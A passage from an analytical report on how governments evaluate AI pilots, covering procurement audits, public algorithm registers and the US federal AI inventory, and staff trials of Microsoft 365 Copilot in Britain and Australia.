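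| What evaluators scored | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| Security controls and reports | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Acceptance of the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Note formats, languages and multiple speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
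| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A supplier needed 371 of the 530 points, with no minimum score on any single item. It could score zero for accuracy, security and bias together and still collect up to 407 points. Signing the standard contract without changes was worth more than twice as many points as writing accurate notes. Presence in Ontario, which included local partnerships, ownership and the location of the head office, was worth 159 points, so a supplier that scored zero on it needed full marks on everything else.

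Supply Ontario disagreed with the recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. It argued that the first stage's mandatory requirements and the second stage's points together gave them appropriate weight. However, the first stage did not filter out inaccurate tools. Suppliers passed it by stating that they met the requirements, and all 20 winners then submitted faulty notes. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future competitions and to require the results of bias tests. It also promised to consider live demonstrations and to find out whether suppliers could make doctors confirm that they had checked each note.

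The test's two recordings are too few to estimate how often a tool makes mistakes in ordinary practice. A tool that names the wrong drug once in two attempts may do so much less often over a thousand. The evaluators also did not compare the tools with doctors who type their own notes, who make mistakes and leave things out too, so the test did not show whether the software does worse. The evaluators looked at notes that no doctor had corrected. OntarioMD's guidelines tell doctors to review every note, so some of these errors would never reach a patient's file. The number that would remain depends on how carefully busy doctors read, and the tools did not have to make doctors sign off the notes.

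The exercise was therefore a technical test, which could not show whether the tools save doctors time or affect patients' treatment. It was still useful for deciding what to buy, since 12 of the 20 tools made the basic error of getting a drug's name wrong. Officials had these results before they approved the suppliers, but their scoring rules gave them almost no weight.

Another Ontario project shows the same weakness. The province bought a service that uses facial recognition to check people's identity before they log in to government websites. The province's rules require tests with data that represent the population. The supplier's 2022 test involved 214 people, a group its own report called "too small". A 2023 test of whether the software could detect fake faces covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The auditors found that the ministry had not challenged these gaps and, at the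 time of the audit, had no plan for better tests or for monitoring bias after the launch.

In this case the ministry agreed with the criticism. It replied that it had since planned a phased introduction with tests on diverse users, and that people could instead prove their identity in person. The auditors did not verify these changes but will return to them in a follow-up report after two years.

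### Missing documents and controls

Many audit findings concern safeguards rather than results. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms in 2022, using a framework it had developed a year earlier with many government organisations because the government had no list of basic requirements of its own. *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, an article in the journal of the international association of audit offices, lists the areas the framework covers as governance, privacy, the model and its data, and general computer controls. The algorithms ranged from simple programs that help send traffic fines to the right address to more complex ones that partly automate decisions. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

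An algorithm may fail such an audit because, for example, it lacks a clear owner or adequate protection against unauthorised access, yet still produce correct decisions. These faults are serious because people may not notice when the algorithm starts to go wrong, but they are weak evidence of how well it works today.

Withdrawing an algorithm can also carry risks. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) cites the Social Insurance Bank, which stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets. Its staff then had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Judging whether the bank was right would require comparing the outcomes of applications before and after the change, which a check of safeguards does not do.

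The Court continued to examine algorithms in 2023 and 2024. In its 2024 count of AI systems, organisations said they had assessed the risks of 132 of the 287 systems they were using or trying out. They had not assessed 81, and they did not know whether the other 74 had been assessed. A third of the systems they classed as high-risk had no risk assessment.

Some of the explanations were reasonable. One organisation said its pilot first had to establish how the AI would work and which data it would need. Several organisations planned to assess the risks only when they put a system into use. That is late for a pilot that involves real people, because a wrong decision can harm them during the pilot too. Most of the existing assessments dealt with privacy, and the Court did not check their quality.

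These figures are separate from those on performance, since a risk assessment is a forecast.

The Ontario audit also found that, of the 20 approved suppliers of note-taking tools, 11 had submitted no outside audit report or certificate on their security, and five had submitted neither a threat assessment nor a privacy assessment. Evaluators also accepted suppliers' assurances that they kept patients' data in Canada. Supply Ontario therefore approved the tools without evidence that they were secure, though they may have been. The agency responded by requiring an annual security report in all its current contracts for these tools.

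### Ten AI projects at the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and turned them into six broad "tenets" in 2021, covering areas such as oversight, testing and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not formal rules, but that the department had signalled that its staff should apply them (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

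GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten projects between June and August 2025. The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance data and help commanders make decisions. Seven officials said their teams would continuously monitor the tool's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Four said no requirements for their project matched the tenets. Six had identified risks in operational use, and four had not.

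The four projects that found no risks are not necessarily safer, because the teams that did find risks may have looked harder. The three officials who did not know about monitoring are a clearer sign of a problem. A target-recognition tool may perform well in trials but worse in new terrain or weather, and without monitoring its users might learn this only from a mistake. Some of the projects were at an early stage, though, and their teams may have settled the question later.

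NPR reported that most of the teams had taken at least the first steps towards meeting the tenets. But the council where officials were meant to discuss responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said collaboration could have helped them with problems during that time. The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. EconoTimes reported that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished in April 2026.

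These findings all concern safeguards and organisation, not how accurately the ten tools worked or whether they helped the units that used them. The department's January 2026 AI strategy calls for metrics that assess how new AI capabilities affect missions, though it puts speed first. GAO conducted its survey before the strategy came out, so the survey cannot show whether project teams now use such metrics.

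GAO recommended that the department define the council's duties and how often it should meet, and that it address the staff shortage. The department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October 2026, eight days after publication. Officials had told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill its vacant posts, so it is doubtful that the department will resolve the shortage.

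### Who collects the lessons of pilots?

Other departments can also learn from a pilot if somebody collects the results. Britain's National Audit Office examined this in 2024. Of the 87 bodies in its autumn 2023 survey, 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes, and 70% were piloting or planning it, with a median of four uses each.

Many of the public bodies were trying similar things, such as extracting information from documents or summarising text. If five departments test similar software, they could agree on one set of measures and compare their results, and a sixth might not need a pilot. Almost three quarters of the bodies rated support for sharing knowledge as very important, a higher share than for any other form of help.

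The Central Digital and Data Office, then a unit of the Cabinet Office, was responsible for bringing the lessons together. The auditors concluded that it needed to do more to collect and build on what departments had learned. The unit accepted this and had begun to set up an AI team for the purpose in late 2023. Departments also did not always have complete information about their own AI activities. Of the 32 bodies with AI in use, only 15 said they always or usually identified AI uses at organisation level before deployment.

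The government had also failed to define success for its overall programme. Its 2021 AI strategy aimed to make the public sector a model of safe and ethical AI use but set no performance metrics. A 2022 action plan contained no outcome measures for that aim. By March 2024, a draft strategy for AI in the public sector still had no performance metrics, funding or single owner.

Expectations were nevertheless high. The Central Digital and Data Office had estimated that almost a third of civil service tasks were routine and that software could automate them, but it had not examined whether this was feasible or what it would cost. Pilots could have tested the estimate by measuring how much work staff still had to do after a department automated a routine task.

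The National Audit Office recommended that the Cabinet Office publish performance metrics and find a way to share what departments learn, so that officials could identify and test tools suitable for wider use. Two years later, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) similarly urged US federal agencies to collect and apply lessons from their AI purchases. The EUROSAI audit offices went further and recommended a minimum standard for reporting on AI projects, because they found that governments were introducing AI faster than they could prove or compare its effects.

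## What algorithm registers and AI inventories say about evaluation

An algorithm register, which some governments call an AI inventory, is a public list of the algorithms or AI systems a government uses, with a record for each. Because it lists individual tools, a register could show what share of a government's pilots had an evaluation, which neither the international surveys nor the audits can do. But most records describe what a tool is for, what technology it uses and who runs it, and few registers have a field for results.

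Registers are also rare. The OECD found open registers in six of the 36 countries it surveyed: Canada, Estonia, France, Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Another five countries had a law or standard on documenting government algorithms but no open register, and 25 had neither. The United States, which was not in the survey, publishes a large inventory.

### One entry, field by field

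Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency of the US Department of Homeland Security, used a program called Hurricane Score on immigrants who live in the community while officials process their cases. The program scored each person's estimated risk of absconding from one to five, with five the highest.

Its entry in the federal inventory follows a form set out in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares the entry with its 2024 version, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) covers the entry's later history. The table gives the main fields.

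| Field on OMB's form | Hurricane Score | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and agency | DHS-2408, Department of Homeland Security | Identity |
| Stage and start date | Deployed, since February 2019 | Status |
| High-impact? | Yes | Risk category |
| Expected benefits | More consistent and efficient case reviews | Forecast |
| Outputs | A score from one to five | Description |
| Demographic variables | Country of origin appeared in 2024 but not in 2025 | Data |
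| Potential impacts | A wrong score could make a person's requirements too strict or too lenient | Forecast |
| Appeal process | Precluded by law | Safeguard |

Other fields cover the problem the tool addresses, the supplier, the security approval, the training data, the use of personal information and the source code. For deployed high-impact uses, agencies also answer nine questions about risk management, including whether they tested the tool before deployment, completed an impact assessment, commissioned an independent review and set up monitoring for adverse effects.

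None of these fields calls for a measured result. The benefits field covers only "expected benefits and positive outcomes". Another field covers the data an agency used to evaluate the model, but not how well the model performed. The question about testing comes closest, but it concerns technical testing and is multiple choice, so an agency can answer it without giving an error rate.

A useful result for Hurricane Score would be the share of people with each score who later absconded. An impact evaluation would go further and compare officers who saw the scores with officers who did not. The department's July 2026 update to its inventory listed the tool as retired, about seven years after ICE first deployed it. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop she guessed that the tool had not helped in the way ICE intended. The inventory contains nothing that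 would confirm or refute her guess.

The 2024 form was slightly better in this respect because it included a question on whether documentation, such as performance metrics and intended use, was available for review. According to Das and colleagues, 17.2% of that year's entries reported complete documentation, 31.9% limited documentation and 16.3% none. OMB dropped the question in 2025.

Entries elsewhere can include more about law and procedure and still omit results. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch municipality's entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. The entry lists the datasets, the legal articles behind the rules, the caseworkers' discretion and the complaints procedure. According to Das and colleagues, the study uncovered problems that the entry did not reveal, such as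 wrongful refusals of benefits.

### Five registers compared

National registers differ widely in size. The Dutch and British totals below come from *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026), which uses 8,368 records collected from national and international lists in the summer of 2026. The Canadian total comes from *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), and the Estonian one from the OECD.

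| Register | Entries | Who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch Algorithm Register | 1,507 | Public bodies, apparently by choice |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | 133 | Public bodies that use algorithms in decisions |
| Canada's federal AI register | 409 | Federal institutions |
| Estonia's repository | Almost 170 | Public institutions, by obligation |
| US federal AI use case inventory | 3,611 | Federal agencies, by obligation, except the Defense Department and intelligence agencies |

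The Dutch and British registers have grown since the OECD counted just over 1,300 Dutch entries and 131 British ones. The British register had only two more entries by mid-2026, so it is either close to complete or growing very slowly. It seems unlikely to be close to complete, since dozens of public bodies told the National Audit Office in 2023 that they were using or trying AI. It is less clear who has to contribute. The OECD found compulsory central lists only in Australia, Canada and Estonia, which implies that contributions to the Dutch and British lists were optional at the end of 2024, but the same chapter describes disclosure under the British standard as mandatory.

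Canada's position is also confusing because it released its federal AI register in November 2025, after the period the survey covered. The OECD may have counted the Algorithmic Impact Assessments that Canadian departments publish.

Australia has a compulsory list of AI uses, but Das and Guha found that reading it requires a special membership. Agencies instead publish short transparency statements. The one from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) mentions a "comprehensive trial" of Microsoft Copilot but gives no results or measures of success. ANAO records its AI tools in a register that it reports to an internal committee.

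A larger inventory does not necessarily mean that a government uses more AI. In the US, NASA's inventory grew from 18 entries in 2024 to 425 in 2025, and a spokeswoman attributed the increase to changed reporting rather than new uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as separate uses of AI, while others did not.

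The US inventory also omits many of the tools that civil servants are most likely to try. Agencies may report common uses of commercial software, such as drafting documents or summarising reports, on a separate form that covers the whole agency. Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies on that form named Copilot. An agency could therefore pilot Copilot with thousands of staff without giving the pilot its own inventory entry, unless the use was high-impact.

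### How many entries are pilots?

In the US inventory, 440 of the 3,611 entries (12%) are pilots, or 13% if the roughly 340 entries with no stage are excluded. In the Dutch register, 91% of the entries with a stage are in operation, so at most 9% of those can be pilots. Das and Guha give no pilot share for Canada or Britain, though 44% of Canadian entries are in development. Estonia records each project's status, but the OECD does not report how many are pilots.

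Across the lists that Das and Guha studied, 16.6% of entries with a recorded stage were pilots. The share was 40.9% in Public Sector Tech Watch, a list of government technology projects from across Europe. The difference probably reflects the purpose of each list more than how often governments experiment. When the Netherlands Court of Audit questioned 70 organisations directly in 2024, 167 of their 433 AI systems, or 39%, were experiments. The Dutch register covers more organisations and simpler algorithms, which could lower its share of pilots, but it probably also misses many pilots.

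Inventories can also mislabel a tool's stage of deployment. The Department of Homeland Security listed a US Coast Guard tool for spotting people in the water as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024, so a count of pilots in early 2026 would have wrongly included it. FedScoop reported that the inventory also listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, until ICE changed its status in July 2026 and gave June 2025 as the starting date.

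### Blank fields for high-impact uses

The most detailed data on checks cover high-impact uses in the United States, which are those whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The 2025 inventory lists 445 such uses, of which the Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilt its figures from OMB's file in August 2026, counted the answers and found more than 70% blank for every safeguard. That percentage is misleading because agencies have to answer these questions only for fully deployed uses. Das and colleagues found that 102 deployed high-impact uses, or 44.9%, had no answer on potential impacts, which implies about 227 such uses in total. The last column divides by that total. Its percentages are upper limits because a few answers may concern uses that agencies had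 not yet deployed.

| Safeguard | Complete or in place | In progress | Blank | Complete, as a share of deployed uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 318 | 20% |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 317 | 16% |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 318 | 16% |
| Ongoing monitoring | 40 | 87 | 318 | 18% |

If all the answers came from deployed uses, agencies had completed or begun testing for 127 of the 227 and had left the question blank for the other 100 (44%). They listed testing as "in progress" for 82 uses, which is odd because the question concerns testing before deployment and these uses were already deployed. Brookings applied a stricter standard and found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some required information.

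Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of the 102 deployed uses without an answer on potential impacts. In *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reported that the department had filled in all nine fields for 90 deployed uses and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. Those numbers add up to 94, so the department seems to have dealt with all of its blanks in April 2026. OMB's central file still did not show these changes when AI Analytics counted it in August.

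This episode shows why a blank does not prove that nobody did the work. The department may have tested its tools long before it completed the form, or it may have hurried to finish by the 3 April deadline. The test dates would show which, but the form does not include them.

Waivers explain almost none of the gaps. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required safeguard if applying it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and found only one waiver in use worth describing, at the Department of Energy. It excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, and the department did not class that tool as high-impact.

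Agencies more often avoid the questions by changing a tool's category. High-impact pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration, although OMB wants agencies to apply them where practicable. In July 2026, ICE moved a tool that reads licence plates from "deployed" back to "pilot" and deleted its answers on safeguards, all of which had read "in progress". It gave no reason. The tool had been operational since September 2025, according to the FedScoop report. Customs and Border Protection reclassified an app that checks travellers' identities as not high-impact and erased answers it had already completed.

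Perversely, these rules require the least disclosure at the pilot stage, when an agency most needs evidence. The inventory lists 440 pilots and the benefits agencies expect from them, but it doesn't show whether anyone is measuring those benefits.

### How complete and accurate are the records?

Early versions of the US inventory had basic errors. GAO reviewed 20 inventories and recommended that 15 agencies correct or complete theirs. Agencies now leave fewer fields empty overall, but a filled-in field may contain very little information.

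Das and colleagues tested this by following tools through the inventories from 2023 to 2025. The inventories had no identifiers that carried over from year to year, so the researchers matched entries by name, description and office, and reviewed uncertain pairs by hand. They found 1,332 matches between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. They may have missed tools whose names changed a great deal.

Of the 272 matched uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 were no longer in the top risk category in 2025. Agencies moved 16 of these to a new category, "presumed high-impact but not high-impact", which requires a written justification. They moved the other 28 straight to "not high-impact", which requires no justification, and gave no explanation for 18 of them. Even the required justifications were often generic. The Department of Justice used the same sentence for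 all 32 of its entries in the new category.

Changes in the answers also depended heavily on which agency was reporting. On the question of whether a use needed a security authorisation, the Department of Justice accounted for 105 of the 110 answers that newly appeared in 2025, and Veterans Affairs for 84 of the 89 that disappeared. It is more likely that each department changed how it filled in the form than that so many of their tools changed at once.

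The question about impact assessments was mandatory in both years for only 26 matched uses. Seventeen of them had an answer in both years, and the other nine had an answer in 2024 but a blank in 2025. For those nine, the 2025 inventory gives readers less information about impact assessments than the 2024 one, even if the tool had not changed.

Agencies can also classify similar tools differently. PATTERN, which estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, has two entries in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. The Department of Health and Human Services classed only two of its nearly 450 entries as high-impact, FedScoop reported. That may be correct, since many health tools only help with research or paperwork, but as a result almost none of the department's entries include answers on testing or monitoring.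 The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses, and its inspector general concluded that the agency needed better classifications, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

International comparisons show that registers covering more kinds of information tend to be less complete. Das and Guha sorted the fields of each list into 23 shared categories, such as purpose, technology and legal basis. The US inventory covered 21 of them, but agencies had filled in an average of only 55%. Argentina's list covered five and was complete. A register can therefore be complete even if it has no field for evaluation.

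Only the French and American lists had a field for external evaluation. The American field is probably the multiple-choice question about independent review, which can be answered without reporting a result. The count may miss some fields because the researchers had to interpret forms with very different wording. For example, they found a field for risks only in the Dutch and American lists, although the OECD describes one in the British standard.

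Das and Guha also checked whether different lists contained the same systems. They confirmed only six matches between the 133 entries in the British register and the 135 British entries in Public Sector Tech Watch. For the Netherlands, they confirmed nine matches between 1,507 national entries and 168 in Public Sector Tech Watch. They probably missed some matches because the lists use different names, but the overlap is so small that none of these lists can be close to complete.

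*Bureaucratic Silences* covers all 409 systems in the Canadian register. Departments use 86% of them internally, mostly for efficiency. The study found that the entries give technical descriptions but leave out how officials use their discretion, what training they receive and how they handle uncertain outputs. A process evaluation would cover these matters, so the register is little help to a department that wants to learn from another's pilot.

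A "yes" on whether a tool was tested before deployment also does not show how large the test was, what it measured or whether the tool passed. Ontario's test of medical note-taking software on two recordings could have received the same "yes" as a trial with thousands of patients.

### Missing pilots

Pilots that end may disappear from a register. OMB requires agencies to list a discontinued use as retired in one more inventory, after which they can omit it. The 2025 file contained 314 retired uses, and the next one doesn't have to include any of them. Some entries disappear sooner. The Transportation Security Administration deleted its entry for AskTSA, an assistant that sorted travellers' queries, without marking it as retired or giving a reason.

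This matters for any estimate of how often governments evaluate pilots. Suppose that 40 pilots ended in one year, of which a government scaled 25 and stopped 15. Officials had results from an outcome evaluation in time for five of the decisions to scale and nine of the decisions to stop. The true rate is

(5 + 9) / (25 + 15) = 14 / 40 = 35%

If the register omits the stopped pilots, an outsider would see five evaluations among 25 pilots and calculate a rate of 20%. That figure could also be too high. If officials had abandoned all 15 stopped pilots without evaluating them, the true rate would be 5 / 40, or 12.5%.

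The problem also exists outside the United States. Das and colleagues report that Pelito and colleagues (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, found that two German registers published no requirement to update entries and did not keep earlier versions. A reader who returned to such a register a year later could not tell which pilots had ended since.

### Fields that would reveal an evaluation rate

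A few additional fields for each pilot would allow outsiders to calculate the rate themselves:

- a permanent identifier that stays the same when the tool's name, office or stage changes;
- the dates on which the pilot began and ended;
- the decision to stop, scale or redesign the tool, with its date and the reason;
- the type of evaluation, if any, and whether it had a comparison group;
- the main measure, its baseline and the result;
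- the date when officials received the results, and a link to the evaluation.

The first three fields show how many pilots officials made a decision on that year, provided that the register keeps pilots after they end. The evaluation rate is the share of those pilots that had outcome results before the decision. Outsiders could also calculate a stricter rate that counts only pilots with a comparison group. The results would matter more than the rate, because another department could use them to decide whether to try a similar tool.

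The US form uses the same field for a pilot's start date and the date when a tool became operational, so an agency that scales a tool can overwrite the first date with the second. Separate fields would preserve both. Agencies also need a way to answer "no evaluation", because a blank could mean that they had none, forgot the question or had not finished.

Researchers have proposed several of these changes. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, a log of changes, an explanation for every reclassification and continued access to retired entries. Das and Guha suggest a common core for all registers, with extra modules on subjects such as risk and evaluation. Georgetown University's Beeck Center argues in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (2026) that state and local governments should measure waiting times, wrongful denials and the burden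 on the public. Those would be good candidates for the main measure in a benefits pilot.

Canada has an early opportunity to adopt such fields because it plans to replace its first register with a second version by the end of 2026. Das and colleagues expect the new entries to overwrite the old ones unless the government adds permanent identifiers and a record of what changed.

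## Departments' own trials of AI tools for staff

Registers often leave out office assistants, but several departments have published evaluations of their own trials. Most tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. The usual measure of success is the time staff report saving.

Two British evaluations published in 2025 cover the same cross-government trial of Copilot but seem to contradict each other. In one, civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day. In the other, the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that Copilot made its staff more productive. The department was one of twelve organisations in the trial and held 1,000 of the 20,000 licences.

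### The cross-government trial

The Government Digital Service, central government's digital unit, ran the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial from 30 September to 31 December 2024. According to its report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 7,115 users, or 36% of licence holders, answered a survey towards the end. They chose a range for their average daily time saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to more than an hour. Analysts took the midpoint of each range, counted the top range as 60 minutes and averaged the results. This gave 26 minutes a day, which would come to 13 days per person over a full working year.

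The Government Digital Service called the Copilot trial an experiment, but it had no comparison group. Users had to judge from memory how long their work would have taken without Copilot. Among users, 82% did not want to go back to working without it, and only 17% noticed no clear time saving.

Survey respondents probably used Copilot more than licence holders who did not respond. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, while about 20% of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. These figures cover different periods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the people who did not use Copilot also did not answer the survey.

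The Government Digital Service acknowledged it could not identify how people spent the time they saved. Users said they did fewer mundane tasks and more strategic work, but nobody measured whether departments answered more letters or finished briefings sooner.

### Diaries and observed tasks at the Department for Business and Trade

*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), by the Department for Business and Trade, included a diary study. The department had given about 70% of its Copilot licences to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. For one week in November 2024, it asked all licence holders to log every task they did with Copilot, noting how long the task took, how long it would have taken without Copilot, whether they used the output and whether they would normally have done the task at all. The department analysed 300 diaries, a response rate of 32%.

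The last two questions changed the results considerably. If someone did not use the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time spent as a loss. Suppose an official spends half an hour generating an image for a newsletter that would otherwise have had none, and estimates that drawing it by hand would have taken two hours. This counts as an hour and a half saved before the adjustment and half an hour lost after it.

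| Task | Times recorded | Hours saved per task, unadjusted | Hours saved per task, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 114 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 234 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 48 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 92 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing emails | 167 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Making presentations | 81 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
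| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −0.6 |

The adjustment may be too strict, since a summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have minuted can still be useful. But it removes savings on work the department never needed.

Self-reports also contained mistakes. Some people combined several tasks into one diary entry, and some misread the question and gave minutes instead of hours. The department removed the errors it could identify.

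To check the diaries, the department watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Quality with Copilot | Quality without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
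| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Each average probably comes from two or three people, so one unusually skilled participant could reverse a result. The department treated the sessions only as a supplement to the diaries. Still, the sessions showed two problems that a survey about time would miss. Copilot users finished their slides almost eight minutes sooner, but the slides were much less accurate. In Excel, they were slower and less accurate than people without Copilot, although diary respondents had reported saving time on data analysis.

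### Why the headline results differ

The two evaluations give similar estimates of time saved. Multiplying the department's adjusted average time saving for each kind of task by the number of tasks gives a total of about 610 hours for the diary week, or two hours per diary. Over five working days, that is roughly 24 minutes a day, compared with 26 minutes in the cross-government survey.

The match is partly luck, because the survey did not adjust for unused outputs or unnecessary tasks. Without those adjustments, the same calculation with the department's averages gives about 56 minutes a day. People who list every task may report more than people who estimate a whole day at once, or this department's staff may have differed from the rest. Either way, two reasonable methods of self-report can produce answers that differ by a factor of two.

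In its Copilot trial, the Department for Business and Trade looked for evidence beyond time savings. It interviewed six staff without licences, who had not noticed any improvement in the productivity of colleagues with Copilot. Some users said they spent the saved time on more valuable work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime. The department concluded that it had no robust evidence of higher productivity, but said it had collected little data on productivity gains because they were not a key aim of the evaluation. The result therefore does not show that Copilot failed to raise productivity.

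The evaluations also measured Copilot use over different periods. The cross-government adoption rate of about 80% counts anyone who used it at least once in 30 days. At the Department for Business and Trade, 64% of licence holders used it in an average week and 30% on an average working day. These rates could all describe the same pattern of use, so an adoption rate means little without the period it covers.

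The department also came close to running a randomised trial. It gave about 300 licences to randomly chosen staff, and could have compared them fairly with a similar random group without licences. Instead, it asked licence holders to name a colleague in a similar role, and recruited the people without Copilot from those names. Only 18% of the diaries came from staff with randomly assigned licences, which implies about 54 respondents, compared with about 246 volunteers. The two groups were equally satisfied, and the department decided that it did not need to weight the results. It did not report whether it had also compared the two groups' time savings.

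### A comparison group at the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Britain's benefits system and jobcentres, also took part in the cross-government trial but continued until March 2025. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 colleagues without a licence. The department randomly selected which unlicensed colleagues to invite, matching their grades and business areas to those of the users. It also fixed its main analyses before collecting the data, so it could not pick the most flattering result afterwards.

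The department estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day, with a margin of error from 17 to 22. That margin covers only chance variation. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, first come, first served, so users may have differed from non-users in ways unrelated to Copilot. The trial had no baseline, and all outcomes were self-reported.

The estimate also depended heavily on one statistical adjustment. Without any adjustment, the difference between the groups was 10 minutes. Adjusting for grade, gender, age, job and health raised it only to 11 or 12 minutes, but also adjusting for interest in AI raised it to 19. The department says people keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway, which would hide part of Copilot's effect. That is possible, but the surveys took place near the end of the trial, when using Copilot may have made people more interested in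 AI. If so, this adjustment could distort the result.

It is also unclear what the 19 minutes measure. The department defined its outcome as the average time people spent per day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and scheduling meetings. It estimated savings of 26 minutes on searching for information, 25 on emails and 24 on summarising. The total for all eight tasks would be lower than the saving on one of them only if Copilot made several others much slower, so the 19 minutes are probably an average per task. But that would imply a total saving of about two and a half hours a day, and only 30% of users said they saved more than an hour. The figure should not be compared with the cross-government trial's 26 minutes, which cover the whole day.

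| | Government Digital Service | Department for Business and Trade | Department for Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | September to December 2024 | October to December 2024 | October 2024 to March 2025 |
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Users who responded | 7,115 (36%) | 300 (32%) | 1,716 (48%) |
| People without Copilot | None | Six interviewed, five observed | 2,535 surveyed |
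| How users reported time | Total saving per day, in ranges | Time for each task, with and without Copilot | Time spent on eight routine tasks, in ranges |
| Main result on time | 26 minutes saved a day | From 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 hours lost, depending on the task | 19 minutes saved a day, probably per task |

This is the strongest of the three designs because the department used a comparison group, but the participants all worked in central offices. The results may not apply to jobcentre staff, who had no access to Copilot during the trial.

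In Australia's whole-of-government Copilot trial, 1,556 people answered a survey before they started using the tool, 1,159 answered a shorter one during the trial and 831 answered the final one, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings*. More than 2,000 participants from over 50 agencies contributed, including through interviews and 17 focus groups. An early survey can provide a baseline if it covers how people currently work. But the final survey had little more than half as many respondents as the first. If people who gave up on Copilot were less likely to answer the final survey, the average response would look better even if nobody's work had changed.

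### Redbox, a tool that changed before its evaluation appeared

Departments can also build their own assistants. The Incubator for AI, a central government team, developed Redbox to summarise documents and draft briefing notes. The Department for Business and Trade adapted the code and had its own version running within a month. In November 2024, *How generative AI is accelerating outcomes in DBT* (Laing, 2024) described "promising early outcomes" from the first users. The trial that the department evaluated ran from December 2024 to March 2025.

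*Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) describes the department's plan for a more thorough evaluation than a single survey. Users would answer a survey before and after they got access, and keep a diary for a week. In a second phase, evaluators would compare Redbox with Copilot by studying people who had both, and analyse the cost-effectiveness of each. The department needed this comparison because it had to choose between maintaining its own tool and paying for a commercial one.

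Central government decided against Redbox while the evaluation was still unpublished. The Incubator for AI retired the Redbox code in December 2025 because, according to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*, Microsoft packages that the government had already bought included similar tools.

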